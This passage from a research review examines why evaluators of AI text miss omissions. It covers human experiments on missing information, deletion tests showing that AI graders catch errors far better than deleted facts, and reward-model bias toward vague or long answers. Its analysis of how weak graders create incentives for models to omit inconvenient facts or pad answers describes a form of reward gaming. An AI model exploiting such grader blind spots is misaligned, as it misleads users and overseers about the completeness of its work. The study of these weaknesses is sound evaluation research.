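The first point is plausible, but the experiments described so far all changed a text's appearance, familiarity or wording without removing a difficult passage. The nearest evidence comes from *Predicting expository text processing* (Follmer, Li and Clariana, 2021), which found that a measure of how densely packed a text's content was helped predict how easy adults found it to understand, even after accounting for established readability measures. However, the study compared different texts, and deleting a passage can also make a text harder to follow. If a writer removed the first sentence of the full summary and kept the second, the summary would begin with "But 31% of the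 drug group dropped out", and the reader would have to guess what the "But" referred to. Removing the dropout sentence doesn't cause this problem because it comes last.

The third point is entirely an extrapolation. In the fluency experiments, the easy and difficult versions had almost the same content, so participants never had to choose between ease and information. A small advantage from ease could disappear once a labeller noticed that only one answer reported the dropout.

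### Detail can make an account more convincing

Some well-known experiments suggest that people would favour the fuller text. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Most participants judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, shows that adding a detail can make a description seem more probable even though it cannot raise the actual probability.

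Bell and Loftus reported in 1989 that trivial details in an eyewitness's testimony could influence mock jurors. But this effect may not be reliable. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites four later studies by Bell and Jones (1994), in which minor details had no statistically significant effect on judgments of honesty.

The feminist detail is persuasive because it fits the description of Linda, whereas the 31% dropout rate complicates the good news about the drug. The Linda result therefore suggests that writers gain from adding details that fit their story, but it is weaker evidence about details that don't fit. The dropout figure could still help the full version if a precise number makes a summary seem better informed.

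### When people know why a text is hard to read

Fluency effects can shrink or reverse when people can see an irrelevant cause for the difficulty. Oppenheimer printed a personal statement on a printer that was low on toner, which left the text faint and streaked. The 27 students in this experiment rated the author as more intelligent when they read the faint copy, at 5.0 against 4.0. Oppenheimer attributes this to the students blaming the printer and then overcorrecting. It is not clear how obvious the cause has to be, because the ornate font lowered ratings even though the few students interviewed afterwards knew the experimenter had chosen it.

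Similarly, when Topolinski and Strack told participants judging word triads that the background music would influence their emotional reactions, they could no longer tell coherent triads from incoherent ones. They had apparently stopped trusting the feeling they would otherwise have used. Someone reading a difficult sentence about dropout has no such outside cause to attribute the difficulty to, since it comes from the content itself.

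People can also learn to interpret ease of reading differently. *Reversing the Truth Effect* tested the idea that people trust easy statements because, in their experience, such statements tend to be true. After a learning phase in which the easy statements tended to be false, participants became more likely to believe the difficult ones. They learned this from statements whose colour contrast made them easy or difficult to read, and it carried over to statements that were easy because of repetition.

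A warning alone may do much less. In the experiment with pleasant and unpleasant words, Topolinski and Strack told half the participants that pleasantness had nothing to do with coherence and asked them to ignore it. Pleasantness still influenced their judgments about as much as it influenced those of the other participants. Labellers might therefore need practice with feedback, including examples of smooth but misleading summaries, more than they need an instruction to disregard style.

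## Experiments on people: how missing information is judged

A smooth summary that leaves out the dropout figures would do less harm if readers noticed the gap, or at least allowed for the possibility of one. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do this, using court cases, product descriptions, card games and imaginary illnesses. People mostly make some allowance for missing information, but not enough.

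### Knowing that half the case is missing

People should find it easiest to allow for missing information when the gap is obvious. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students six short legal disputes based on real cases. In one, a drugstore manager told a visiting union representative to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. The representative refused, the police arrested him for trespassing, and he sued the store for false arrest. His side argued that the store had allowed such visits for three years, and the store's side argued that the union contract let the manager restrict them. All the students read a background paragraph containing all the facts, so each side's arguments were easy to anticipate.

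Some students read both sides' arguments and voted. The others read either the background alone or the background and one side's arguments. For every case, the researchers reminded this second group that the voters had seen more. All the students then predicted how many of 20 voters had backed the plaintiff and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number, with a narrower range meaning more confidence.

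| What students read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff | Width of the range, in votes | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

Students who had read one side leaned towards it. They should also have been less sure of their predictions than students who had read both sides, because they had to guess the missing arguments as well as the vote, but their ranges were slightly narrower, by less than one vote. Only the students who had read the plaintiff's side were less accurate than those who had read both. The lean can be much larger than the difference in confidence. When actors delivered the arguments on video to another 203 students, the predictions of the two one-sided groups differed by nearly five votes.

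Brenner and colleagues suggest that people's confidence depends mainly on how consistent their information is. One side's story rarely contradicts itself, and the same is true of the thin summary, which reports a benefit and nothing that counts against it.

Asking students about the arguments they had not seen removed most of their bias toward the side they had read. In the last experiment, half the students had to say, before making their prediction, whether they expected the unseen arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. In this group, the predictions of those who saw the plaintiff's side and those who saw the defendant's differed by 2.7 votes, compared with 7.1 among students who were not asked. On average, the students expected the other side's arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the bias apparently came mainly from not thinking about those arguments at all.

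### Descriptions that set their own standard

The students in the legal experiments knew what was missing, whereas consumer researchers study *omission neglect*, in which people fail to notice or allow for missing information about a product. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022), people may treat a partial description as complete, or assume that the missing features resemble the ones they have read about.

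A description can also change which features people think matter. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003), 171 students read about four features of a bicycle. Some read about its frame, comfort, cornering and styling, and others read about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the description away and asked them which features matter most in judging a bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four in the other description.

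This result is worrying for anyone who relies on readers to spot gaps. A reader who knows little about drug trials may take the thin summary as a guide to what such a summary should contain, and so not think to look for dropout.

Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found three conditions under which people did better:

- **Expertise.** Students who knew a lot about bicycles named the features they had read about only slightly more often than the others (2.22 against 1.78). There were just 18 of these students, so this is weak evidence.
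- **Comparison.** Students rated a car described by its price and three good features at 1.29 on a scale from −4 to 4. When they also read about a second car, described by six other good features, the first car's rating fell to 0.66.
- **A list of criteria.** Before rating a car, students divided 100% of importance among its features. With only the three described features and "all other attributes" to choose from, they gave those three 81%. With nine features listed, the same three got 35%. The car's rating was 1.65 with the short list and 0.31 with the long one. (The article prints these two ratings in the opposite order, but its text makes the direction clear.)

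The list is the most practical remedy because it doesn't require an expert or a better product for comparison, though someone has to know what belongs on it.

### When absence is a clue

The absence of a feature is sometimes evidence, and it can be as strong as the evidence from its presence. Suppose a letter appears on 90 of the 100 cards in one deck and on 10 of the 100 in another, and someone draws a card from a deck chosen at random. If the card has the letter, the first deck is nine times as likely as the second, and if it doesn't, the second is nine times as likely as the first.

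People tend to give more weight to what is present than to what is absent, which is called the *feature-positive effect*. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues, in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, tested it with 126 students and problems like the one above, using four or five letters at a time. The letters on the card always pointed to one deck and the missing letters to the other. Students could answer "deck 1", "deck 2" or "equiprobable".

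In the first study, students were right about 66% of the time when the letters on the card pointed to the correct deck. When the missing letters pointed to it, they were right about 33% of the time, no better than guessing. The gap remained in another study, at about 60% and 26%, even though its tables showed how often each letter was missing rather than how often it appeared.

The researchers also told the students exactly which letters were missing, whereas the thin summary doesn't list the facts it leaves out. Experienced people may do better in their own field, however. Cherubini and colleagues found only one earlier study that directly tested the effect in judging hypotheses. In that 1981 study, Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead found no significant tendency among physicians to undervalue absent symptoms, but warned that an absent symptom might have coincided with another symptom that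 was present.

### A preference for fewer loose ends

Neglect and the feature-positive effect would make people fail to notice omissions, whereas *latent scope bias*, a preference for explanations that make fewer unverified predictions, could make people prefer them.

Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, used problems about spells. Delimenta causes lumps and spots, while Homorula causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, but nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. Which spell explains his lumps? If the spells are equally common and always cause their symptoms, the answer follows from Bayes' rule:

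odds of Delimenta against Homorula = (ratio of how common they are) × (ratio of how often they cause lumps) = 1 × 1 = 1

Neither spell is the better explanation, but for problems of this kind, 72% of answers favoured the spell with fewer effects, 7% favoured the one with more, and the rest chose neither. In a later version, the researchers told participants that the spells were equally common and always worked, and made them pick one. Participants picked the spell with fewer effects 80% of the time.

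The size of the bias is in dispute. Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, ran six experiments with 2,200 people and found that the bias was weak at best when they could answer that both explanations were equally likely. Only a minority seemed to reason badly. Others may have sensibly inferred that an easily seen symptom is probably absent if nobody has reported it. Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024) replied in *The latent scope bias* with a review of 44 studies, most of which found the bias, and two new experiments in which people typed their own answers. The narrower explanation got 55% and 62% of the answers, and the broader one 8% and 6%.

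The preference therefore looks real, though its strength may depend on the form of the question. If forced choices strengthen it, that matters for preference data, because labellers often have to pick one of two answers. A labeller who can't check the 31% dropout figure might treat it as an unverified claim and favour the summary without it. The analogy is imperfect because Homorula predicts bumps that nobody has looked for, while the full summary reports something the researchers measured.

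### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that withholding information shouldn't help whoever withholds it. In a simple example, three companies have drugs of quality 1, 2 and 3, where 3 is the best. Each company can publish its drug's true quality or stay silent, but it can't lie. Buyers know all this, and each company wants them to think as highly of its drug as possible.

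If all three stay silent, buyers can only assume the average quality, which is 2. The company with the best drug gains by publishing its 3. Buyers now know that a silent company has quality 1 or 2, so they assume 1.5, and the company with quality 2 gains by publishing too. Only the worst drug is left, and buyers correctly conclude that silence means 1. This process, called *unravelling*, requires sceptical buyers. If they assumed that a silent company's drug had quality 2.2, the company with quality 2 would do better to stay silent.

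*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this argument with a game played by 324 people. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. If unravelling worked, senders would report every number from 2 up, and receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

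Senders reported about 95% of 4s and 5s. But when players kept the same role throughout and got no feedback, senders reported only 42% of 2s. Hiding a 2 was a good decision because receivers who heard nothing guessed 2.24 on average, although the hidden numbers actually averaged 1.73.

Receivers partly accounted for the silence. If they had ignored it, they would have guessed about 3, the average of all five numbers, but their guesses were roughly 60% of the way from there to the right answer. They fell short because they underestimated how often senders disclosed middling numbers. For example, they thought senders reported 27% of 2s, so they expected too many 2s among the hidden numbers.

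The table shows what happened by the last 15 rounds.

| Condition | True average when the sender was silent | Receivers' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Changing roles, feedback after every round | 1.46 | 1.50 |

Learning the true number after every round almost eliminated the error, but little else helped. People who had played both roles still guessed too high, and so did people playing for ten times the money. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed players in the changing-role groups how often senders had reported each number, but this didn't significantly lower the players' guesses.

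In the game, a receiver always knew that the sender had a number and had chosen to hide it. A reader of the thin summary can't be sure of this, because the writer may not have had the dropout figures or may have left them out just to be brief. So readers would probably be less suspicious than the receivers were, and often rightly.

### Physicians checking AI drafts

A study of physicians suggests that people do not miss omissions more often than false statements, contrary to what the evidence above suggests. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients with AI-written draft replies. Four drafts contained either a factual inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors adequately, and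 they sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits.

The remaining 25% to 35% dealt with a given error, and that narrow range leaves little room for a large difference between omissions and inaccuracies. Four drafts are too few to show that the two are equally easy to catch, and the planted omissions may have been very obvious. The physicians also had an advantage over most readers, because they were experts and each patient's message gave them an idea of what the reply should cover.

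With the illustrative penalties from the theory section, a writer would have no incentive to omit information if people caught omissions and errors at the same rate, even if that rate were only 30%. People who miss most omissions encourage omission only if they are noticeably better at catching errors.

### From labellers to reward models

None of these experiments involved people labelling answers for a reward model. The closest is the comparison between two cars, which is fairly reassuring because labellers also see two answers side by side. But if both answers come from the same model, both may omit the dropout figures, and the label then can't train the reward model to value them.

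Even inattentive labellers can teach a reward model to value completeness. Suppose they compare the full and thin summaries many times, notice the missing dropout in 30% of comparisons, and choose the full summary whenever they do. If they split evenly the rest of the time, the full summary wins 65% of comparisons, and its score under the Bradley–Terry model is about 0.62 higher. The thin summary would come out ahead only if it won more than 71% of the comparisons in which the labeller missed the gap. That would take a strong pull beyond neglect, such as ease of reading or a dislike of claims that the labeller can't verify.

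Developers could adopt some of the remedies with little effort. A labelling form could list what a good answer should cover, or have labellers note what each answer leaves out before they choose the better one. As with ease of reading, feedback on individual answers looks more promising than a general warning, judging by how little the overall reporting rates helped the receivers. But that feedback has to come from someone who knows what each answer left out.

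The psychological explanations don't apply to learned evaluators. A reward model learns whatever pattern in the text best predicts the labels; it doesn't get distracted or forget to consider the other side. A prompted AI grader may not depend on labels for that task at all. Human neglect could therefore explain a gap in the training data, but it can't by itself explain why the graders tested by Fox and colleagues caught altered facts more reliably than deleted ones.

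## Deletion tests: whether AI graders notice that something is missing

To test whether an AI grader notices omissions, researchers delete a known fact from a complete text and have the grader score both versions. They also add or alter a fact in other copies to compare how well the grader detects omissions with how well it detects errors.

Paired discrimination counts ties as half. If a grader scores the cut version lower in 27 of 100 pairs, the same in 63 and higher in 10, the result is (27 + 63/2)/100, or 0.585. This measure is closer to what happens in training, where an optimiser compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt.

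When a grader sees one text at a time, *single-text detection* is the share of flawed texts it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of intact texts it flags. Detection has to be compared with the false-alarm rate, because a grader that flags every text catches every omission. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if it exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

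### Missing lines in poems and code

The simplest deletion test involves no grading. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and told them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers and sets of changes to computer code. A short program could find every missing line by comparing the two versions.

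The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored an F1 of 71%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70% and GPT-4o 42%. No model scored above 40% on code. Three of the models also took a reversed test, in which they had to find lines the researchers had inserted. The table gives F1 for both tests.

| Model | Deleted from poems | Deleted from code | Inserted in poems | Inserted in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 35.7% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
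| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2% | 31.3% | 99.5% | 92.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 29.0% | 99.5% | 86.2% |

The average gap is 57 percentage points, but the comparison is not quite fair. The inserted lines were about Harry Potter, and the researchers told the models so. A model could find such a line in a poem without looking at the original.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which most language models draw on earlier text. Each word or part of a word has a "key", and the model finds relevant material by matching these keys. A deleted line has no keys to match. To test this explanation, they put the placeholder "missing line" wherever they had removed something. F1 rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick.

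That result fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, since a placeholder would make the gap easier for any reader to find, human or AI. Placeholders also can't fix the problem in graders, because whoever inserts one must already know where the gap is.

All 14 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and far stronger ones have replaced them, so these scores are out of date. Letting a model reason before answering helped a little, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 64% to 71% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 67% to 70%.

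### Clinical notes with one fact removed

A grader's usual task is harder than AbsenceBench in one respect, because a summary or a clinical note rewords its source and can't be compared with it line by line. Fox and colleagues tested this case with 500 pairs of clinical notes. Their consultations came from two public collections, with actors or simulated patients, and from scenarios written for the purpose. They built the pairs in four steps:

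1. A language model listed the facts in the transcript of a consultation without seeing any note, and further models audited the list.
2. Models corrected a note of the consultation until it agreed with the list. This became the intact note.
3. A model removed one fact from the note, or added or altered one.
4. Other model checks confirmed the edit, and the researchers discarded the pairs that failed.

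The second step proved necessary. When the researchers had models audit 98 notes that clinicians had written for the public collections, every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript.

Facts were hard to remove completely because about a third of those in the intact notes appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the checks. The researchers therefore sorted the omissions by how much of the fact remained. Of the 293 omissions in the main test, 150 were complete, 86 left a fragment of the fact, and 57 left the whole fact stated elsewhere in the note. The main test also included 202 notes with an added or altered fact and 112 intact notes.

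Fox and colleagues then compared eight grader designs, all using the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off and the transcript provided. The designs differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the grader gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers ran it once or combined eight runs.

| Told to check | Answer | Runs | Paired, errors | Paired, omissions | Cut notes flagged | Intact notes flagged |
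|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
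| Accuracy and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design was far better at distinguishing notes with errors from intact notes than at distinguishing notes with omissions from intact ones. The overall range for omissions, 0.50 to 0.63, slightly overstates the problem, because four of the designs had no instructions about missing content. But the designs that were told to check completeness still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

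The grader responded only slightly more when the missing fact was clinically critical than when it was peripheral, so the deletion of dispensable facts doesn't explain the result either. For the best design, paired discrimination was 0.68 for critical facts and 0.57 for peripheral ones.

None of the eight designs was usable on single notes. The yes/no graders that checked completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with content removed, but they also flagged about a third of the intact ones.

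#### Blindness, not preference

These results support omission blindness but not omission preference, which would need paired discrimination clearly below 0.5. Ties explain most of the low scores. When the grader gave a single score for accuracy and completeness, the cut note scored the same as the full note in 63% of pairs, lower in 27% and higher in 10%. Combining eight runs broke some of the ties. The cut note then scored lower in 43% of pairs and higher in 16%, so when this grader scored the two notes differently, it usually favoured the fuller one.

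A reward model could still prefer text that omits detail. These graders had a transcript to check against and instructions about accuracy, whereas a reward model scores general quality from the prompt and answer alone, so ease of reading may count for more.

#### What the detection rates mean for a writer

The theory section assumed that an evaluator catches 90% of false claims and 10% of gaps. The 10% figure looks about right for the best of the eight designs, which flagged 8.3% of cut notes. The 90% figure may be too high. When Fox and colleagues also ran this design on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, it caught 51% of them at a 10% false-alarm rate.

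With the same illustrative penalties as before and no allowance for false alarms, those two rates give a threshold of

1 − (1 + 0.083 × 4) / (0.513 × 5) ≈ 0.48

A writer would then gain by omitting a claim only when it is more likely false than true, which is roughly what a reader would want if true and false claims matter equally. But the MEDEC texts came without a source document, which probably made their errors harder to catch. If the grader had a transcript to check against and caught 90% of errors, a writer would gain by omitting any claim less than 70% likely to be true. A grader that misses gaps therefore creates a strong incentive to omit only if it is also good at catching errors.

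#### Other graders, and who ran the test

Fox and colleagues reran two of the designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Paired discrimination was 0.95 and 0.96 for errors, against 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions, so the gap isn't limited to one family of models. But with the better of the two designs, the model also flagged 19% to 21% of the cut notes and at most 4% of the intact ones, which is modest but usable detection from one ordinary prompt. Users can't switch off Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, which may account for some of the improvement.

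The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, and the study recommends the company's own detection method. The researchers have published the note pairs, prompts and verdicts, so others can check the results. However, no outside clinician has confirmed that the deleted facts belonged in the notes.

### Remedies that barely helped

The table shows three of the five remedies that Fox and colleagues tried. On average, mentioning completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.052, asking for a score instead of a verdict by 0.053, and combining eight runs by 0.036. When the grader judged single notes, these changes mostly made it stricter or more lenient with all notes, whether cut or intact.

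The fourth remedy was to change the wording of the prompt for Composo's own accuracy grader, which included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not improve paired discrimination, which went from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.556 and increased the share of cut notes flagged from 13% to 26%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12%. This was the only easy change with a clear benefit, although the grader still raised too many false alarms to be usable.

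Finally, the researchers used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In the main attempt, one rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it but lost 2.3 points on 47 new ones. Another gained almost nothing on the new consultations. A prompt from an earlier attempt had seemed equally ineffective, but it did much better under different settings.

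### Listing the facts first

Graders did better when they checked for specific facts instead of judging whether anything was missing. In the enumerate-then-check method, a model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A grader then looks for each fact in the note and marks it present or absent. For the drug trial, the grader would answer questions such as "Does the summary give the dropout in each group?" instead of "Is the summary complete?"

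On 131 omissions from the 47 held-out consultations, this method reached a paired discrimination of 0.79. The best of the eight ordinary designs ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 over three runs on the same notes. Giving the grader a list of facts accounts for only about a third of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues added the list to an ordinary grader's prompt but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The rest of the improvement came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

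Flagging a note if any critical fact is absent catches more omissions than averaging the verdicts into a coverage score. The list has about 38 facts per note, so losing one hardly changes the average. Intact notes averaged 95.3% coverage and cut notes 92.9%. On the held-out notes, the critical-fact rule caught 21% of the omissions and a cut-off on the average caught 8%, both with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Over the full test, the rule caught 24.6% of all omissions and 39.7% of the critical ones, with 2.7% false alarms.

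If a training reward is the plain average of 38 verdicts, a model that leaves out the one fact that matters loses less than 3% of the reward.

The earlier GEPA prompt told the grader to list the transcript's facts and check each one, but the grader couldn't do this with reasoning switched off and a short limit on its answer. Using the same prompt with room to reason, it caught 36.9% of omissions, and 58.9% of the critical ones, with 6.2% false alarms. This cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps, but the grader gave only a score and didn't identify the missing fact.

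The test may favour the enumerate-then-check method, because the researchers also built the test by first having a model list the transcript's facts. Two results make this worry less serious. A cruder recipe with different prompts, modelled on the open-source evaluation library RAGAS, did about as well on paired omissions. And when the enumerating method and the best ordinary grader disagreed about ten notes, a physician who didn't know which method had made which judgment sided with the enumerating method every time, though that physician was one of the study's authors. Neither method's cut-off worked unchanged on notes from commercial products, where false alarms rose sharply.

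#### A recipe that reversed the gap

The RAGAS-style recipe is the exception to the pattern in the eight designs, scoring higher on omissions (0.81) than on errors (0.71). The enumerate-then-check method had the same bias, scoring 0.80 on omissions and 0.66 on errors in its fuller version. A false statement doesn't remove any fact from the list, so it does little to lower a coverage score. A developer who switched to such a grader to prevent omission could therefore encourage fabrication, and would also need an accuracy grader. The GEPA prompt avoided this tradeoff, scoring 0.98 on errors.

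The unmodified RAGAS-style method was useless for detecting omissions in single notes. It checked about 62 facts per consultation, many of them trivial, and flagged 99% of intact notes as incomplete.

#### More reasoning

Current models usually reason before they answer, so the tests with reasoning switched off may understate what graders can do. Fox and colleagues checked this on the held-out notes. A large reasoning allowance raised an ordinary grader's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, and the GEPA prompt's from 0.55 to 0.67. A hand-written prompt with eight worked examples gained almost nothing. Even with both the list of facts and the reasoning allowance, an ordinary grader reached only 0.70.

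Reasoning also improved error detection, and by more than it improved omission detection, so the gap between the two widened. Only 20 of the held-out pairs contained errors, which is enough to suggest that the gap widened but not to estimate by how much. Under the theory, a grader that improves more at catching errors than at noticing omissions can give a writer more reason to omit, even though it has become better at both.

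### Facts that survive elsewhere

Nearly every method failed when the note still stated the deleted fact elsewhere. The rule about critical facts flagged none of these 57 notes, and the GEPA prompt flagged four (7%), about its false-alarm rate. More reasoning didn't help. Only the Gemini version of the enumerate-then-check method did better than chance in paired comparisons, at 0.64, and the rule still flagged none of the notes.

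It is debatable whether this is a failure. If the drug trial summary dropped the dropout figures from its results but kept them under "limitations", a careful reader could still find them, so it would be reasonable for a grader to let it pass. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of 61 such notes, so a reader who goes straight to the usual section will miss it. They suggest checking coverage section by section. I would treat these cases as misplaced more than missing information, and put more weight on the complete removals, of which the GEPA prompt caught 53%.

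### Natural gaps in answers to patients

Real omissions are messier than planted deletions, where the tester knows what was removed. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used unaltered chatbot answers to medical questions. In one set of 540 answers, clinicians had marked what was missing and how much harm the omission could do. In another set of 1,281, a model had checked each answer against criteria written by clinicians. Three language models then graded the answers for completeness, using three kinds of rubric.

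The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen complete answer scores above a randomly chosen incomplete one, counting ties as half. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Clinicians relying on these graders to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

Adding worked examples and an instruction to look for missing information made the graders flag many more answers. In one comparison, Llama 3.3 went from catching 4% of the incomplete answers to catching 47%. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to a lower threshold for flagging, which is broadly right but not in every case. AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, rose in seven of the twelve comparisons and fell in five. In the Llama comparison above, it rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

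The graders' explanations are more informative than their verdicts. When a grader passed an answer that the clinicians considered incomplete, its explanation showed no sign of the clinicians' concern in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the rubric. When both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 25% of the time. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia.

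Graders also flagged gaps that clinicians thought unimportant, and these made up 50% to 81% of the graders' false alarms. A model trained on such a grader might learn to add unnecessary material without getting better at including what matters.

This study can't show that omissions are harder to detect than errors, because it had no errors for comparison. The low AUC may partly reflect reasonable disagreement about what a complete answer contains. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models tested, also compared the graders' explanations with the clinicians' and classified the disagreements, so those percentages are approximate.

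### Graders that never see the source

All the graders of clinical notes had the transcript. Many graders see only the user's prompt and the answer, so even a skilled grader cannot tell when the answer omits a fact from the source.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI system that was asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't allow the cost to be determined, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A grader that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same grader could also see the passages, it flagged the answer and quoted the range.

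The researchers had three models judge whether 1,100 claims were supported, with and without the source document. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims left alone, so chance is again 0.5. The models scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Using a more expensive model didn't make up for the missing document, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

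Giving graders the document helped mostly by reducing false alarms rather than by helping them find more errors. Their false-alarm rate on supported claims was 43% without the document and 15% with it. When a grader flags true claims, writers have a reason to leave them out. Under the illustrative penalties in the theory section, a writer does better to omit even a claim that is certainly true if the chance of a false alarm exceeds 28%, and the 43% rate without the document is well above that. The penalties are invented, and these graders judged isolated claims instead of scoring whole answers, but it seems clear that false alarms favor omission.

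Giving the grader a reference answer doesn't always fix this. Kumar and colleagues tested a grader on news summaries, and with the original article it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When they added a correct human-written summary as a reference, the figure rose to 70%. They suggest that the grader treated true details as unsupported when the reference left them out. If so, a reference with few details would encourage summaries with few details, because the grader would treat every extra fact as suspect. The reference did help on questions with a single correct answer.

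#### Revising on the grader's advice

Such a grader can also do harm when a system rewrites its work to satisfy it. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested this on 1,080 answers to instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit. The answers initially met 84% of the requirements. The table shows the share they met after one revision.

| What the writing model received | Requirements met |
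|---|---|
| Comments from a grader that saw only the answer | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Comments from a grader that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| A program's exact list of the failures | 90% |

Using comments from the grader that saw only the answer, the writing model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. With no comments, it fixed 98 and broke 56. Further rounds on a subset of the answers made things worse.

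In a more realistic test than hiding the whole task, the grader saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, which a developer might put in separate hidden instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. On factual questions, where the grader saw the question but not the source, correct answers fell from 77% to 73%, about the same as after a bare instruction to revise.

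The researchers counted broken requirements and wrong answers, not lost facts, so the experiment doesn't show that revision makes text less detailed. But it does suggest that anyone building such a loop should give the grader the source and the full instructions before letting a model act on its comments.

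## Preference tests: whether evaluators favour predictable, vague or long answers

The graders of clinical notes had instructions to look for faults. Reward models have no such instructions, and many AI graders only have to pick the better of two answers. Both might therefore favour an answer because it is smooth, vague or long.

Ordinary data can't easily reveal these preferences, because features of a text tend to occur together. Long answers are often more thorough, for example. Researchers therefore build *counterfactual pairs*, which are two versions of an answer to the same prompt that differ mainly in one feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a reward model's bias towards a feature as an average over such pairs:

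bias = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

A language model usually writes the altered version, and it may change more than the feature being tested. Wang and colleagues use rewriters from three companies, so that one model's quirks are less likely to explain the result. Bharadwaj and colleagues have a model rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compare the two rewrites, so both versions show the effects of rewriting.

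### Vague answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. For each feature they made pairs for 100 questions and took the majority view of three human judges on every pair. They then ran four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, and three AI graders: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used two measures:

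skew = pairs where the evaluator prefers the altered version / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs where the evaluator and the human majority disagree / all pairs

Suppose an evaluator prefers the vague version in six out of ten pairs, people prefer it in three, and both prefer it in two. The skew is 60%. Only the evaluator prefers the vague version in four pairs, and only people prefer it in one, so they disagree on five of the ten pairs and miscalibration is 50%.

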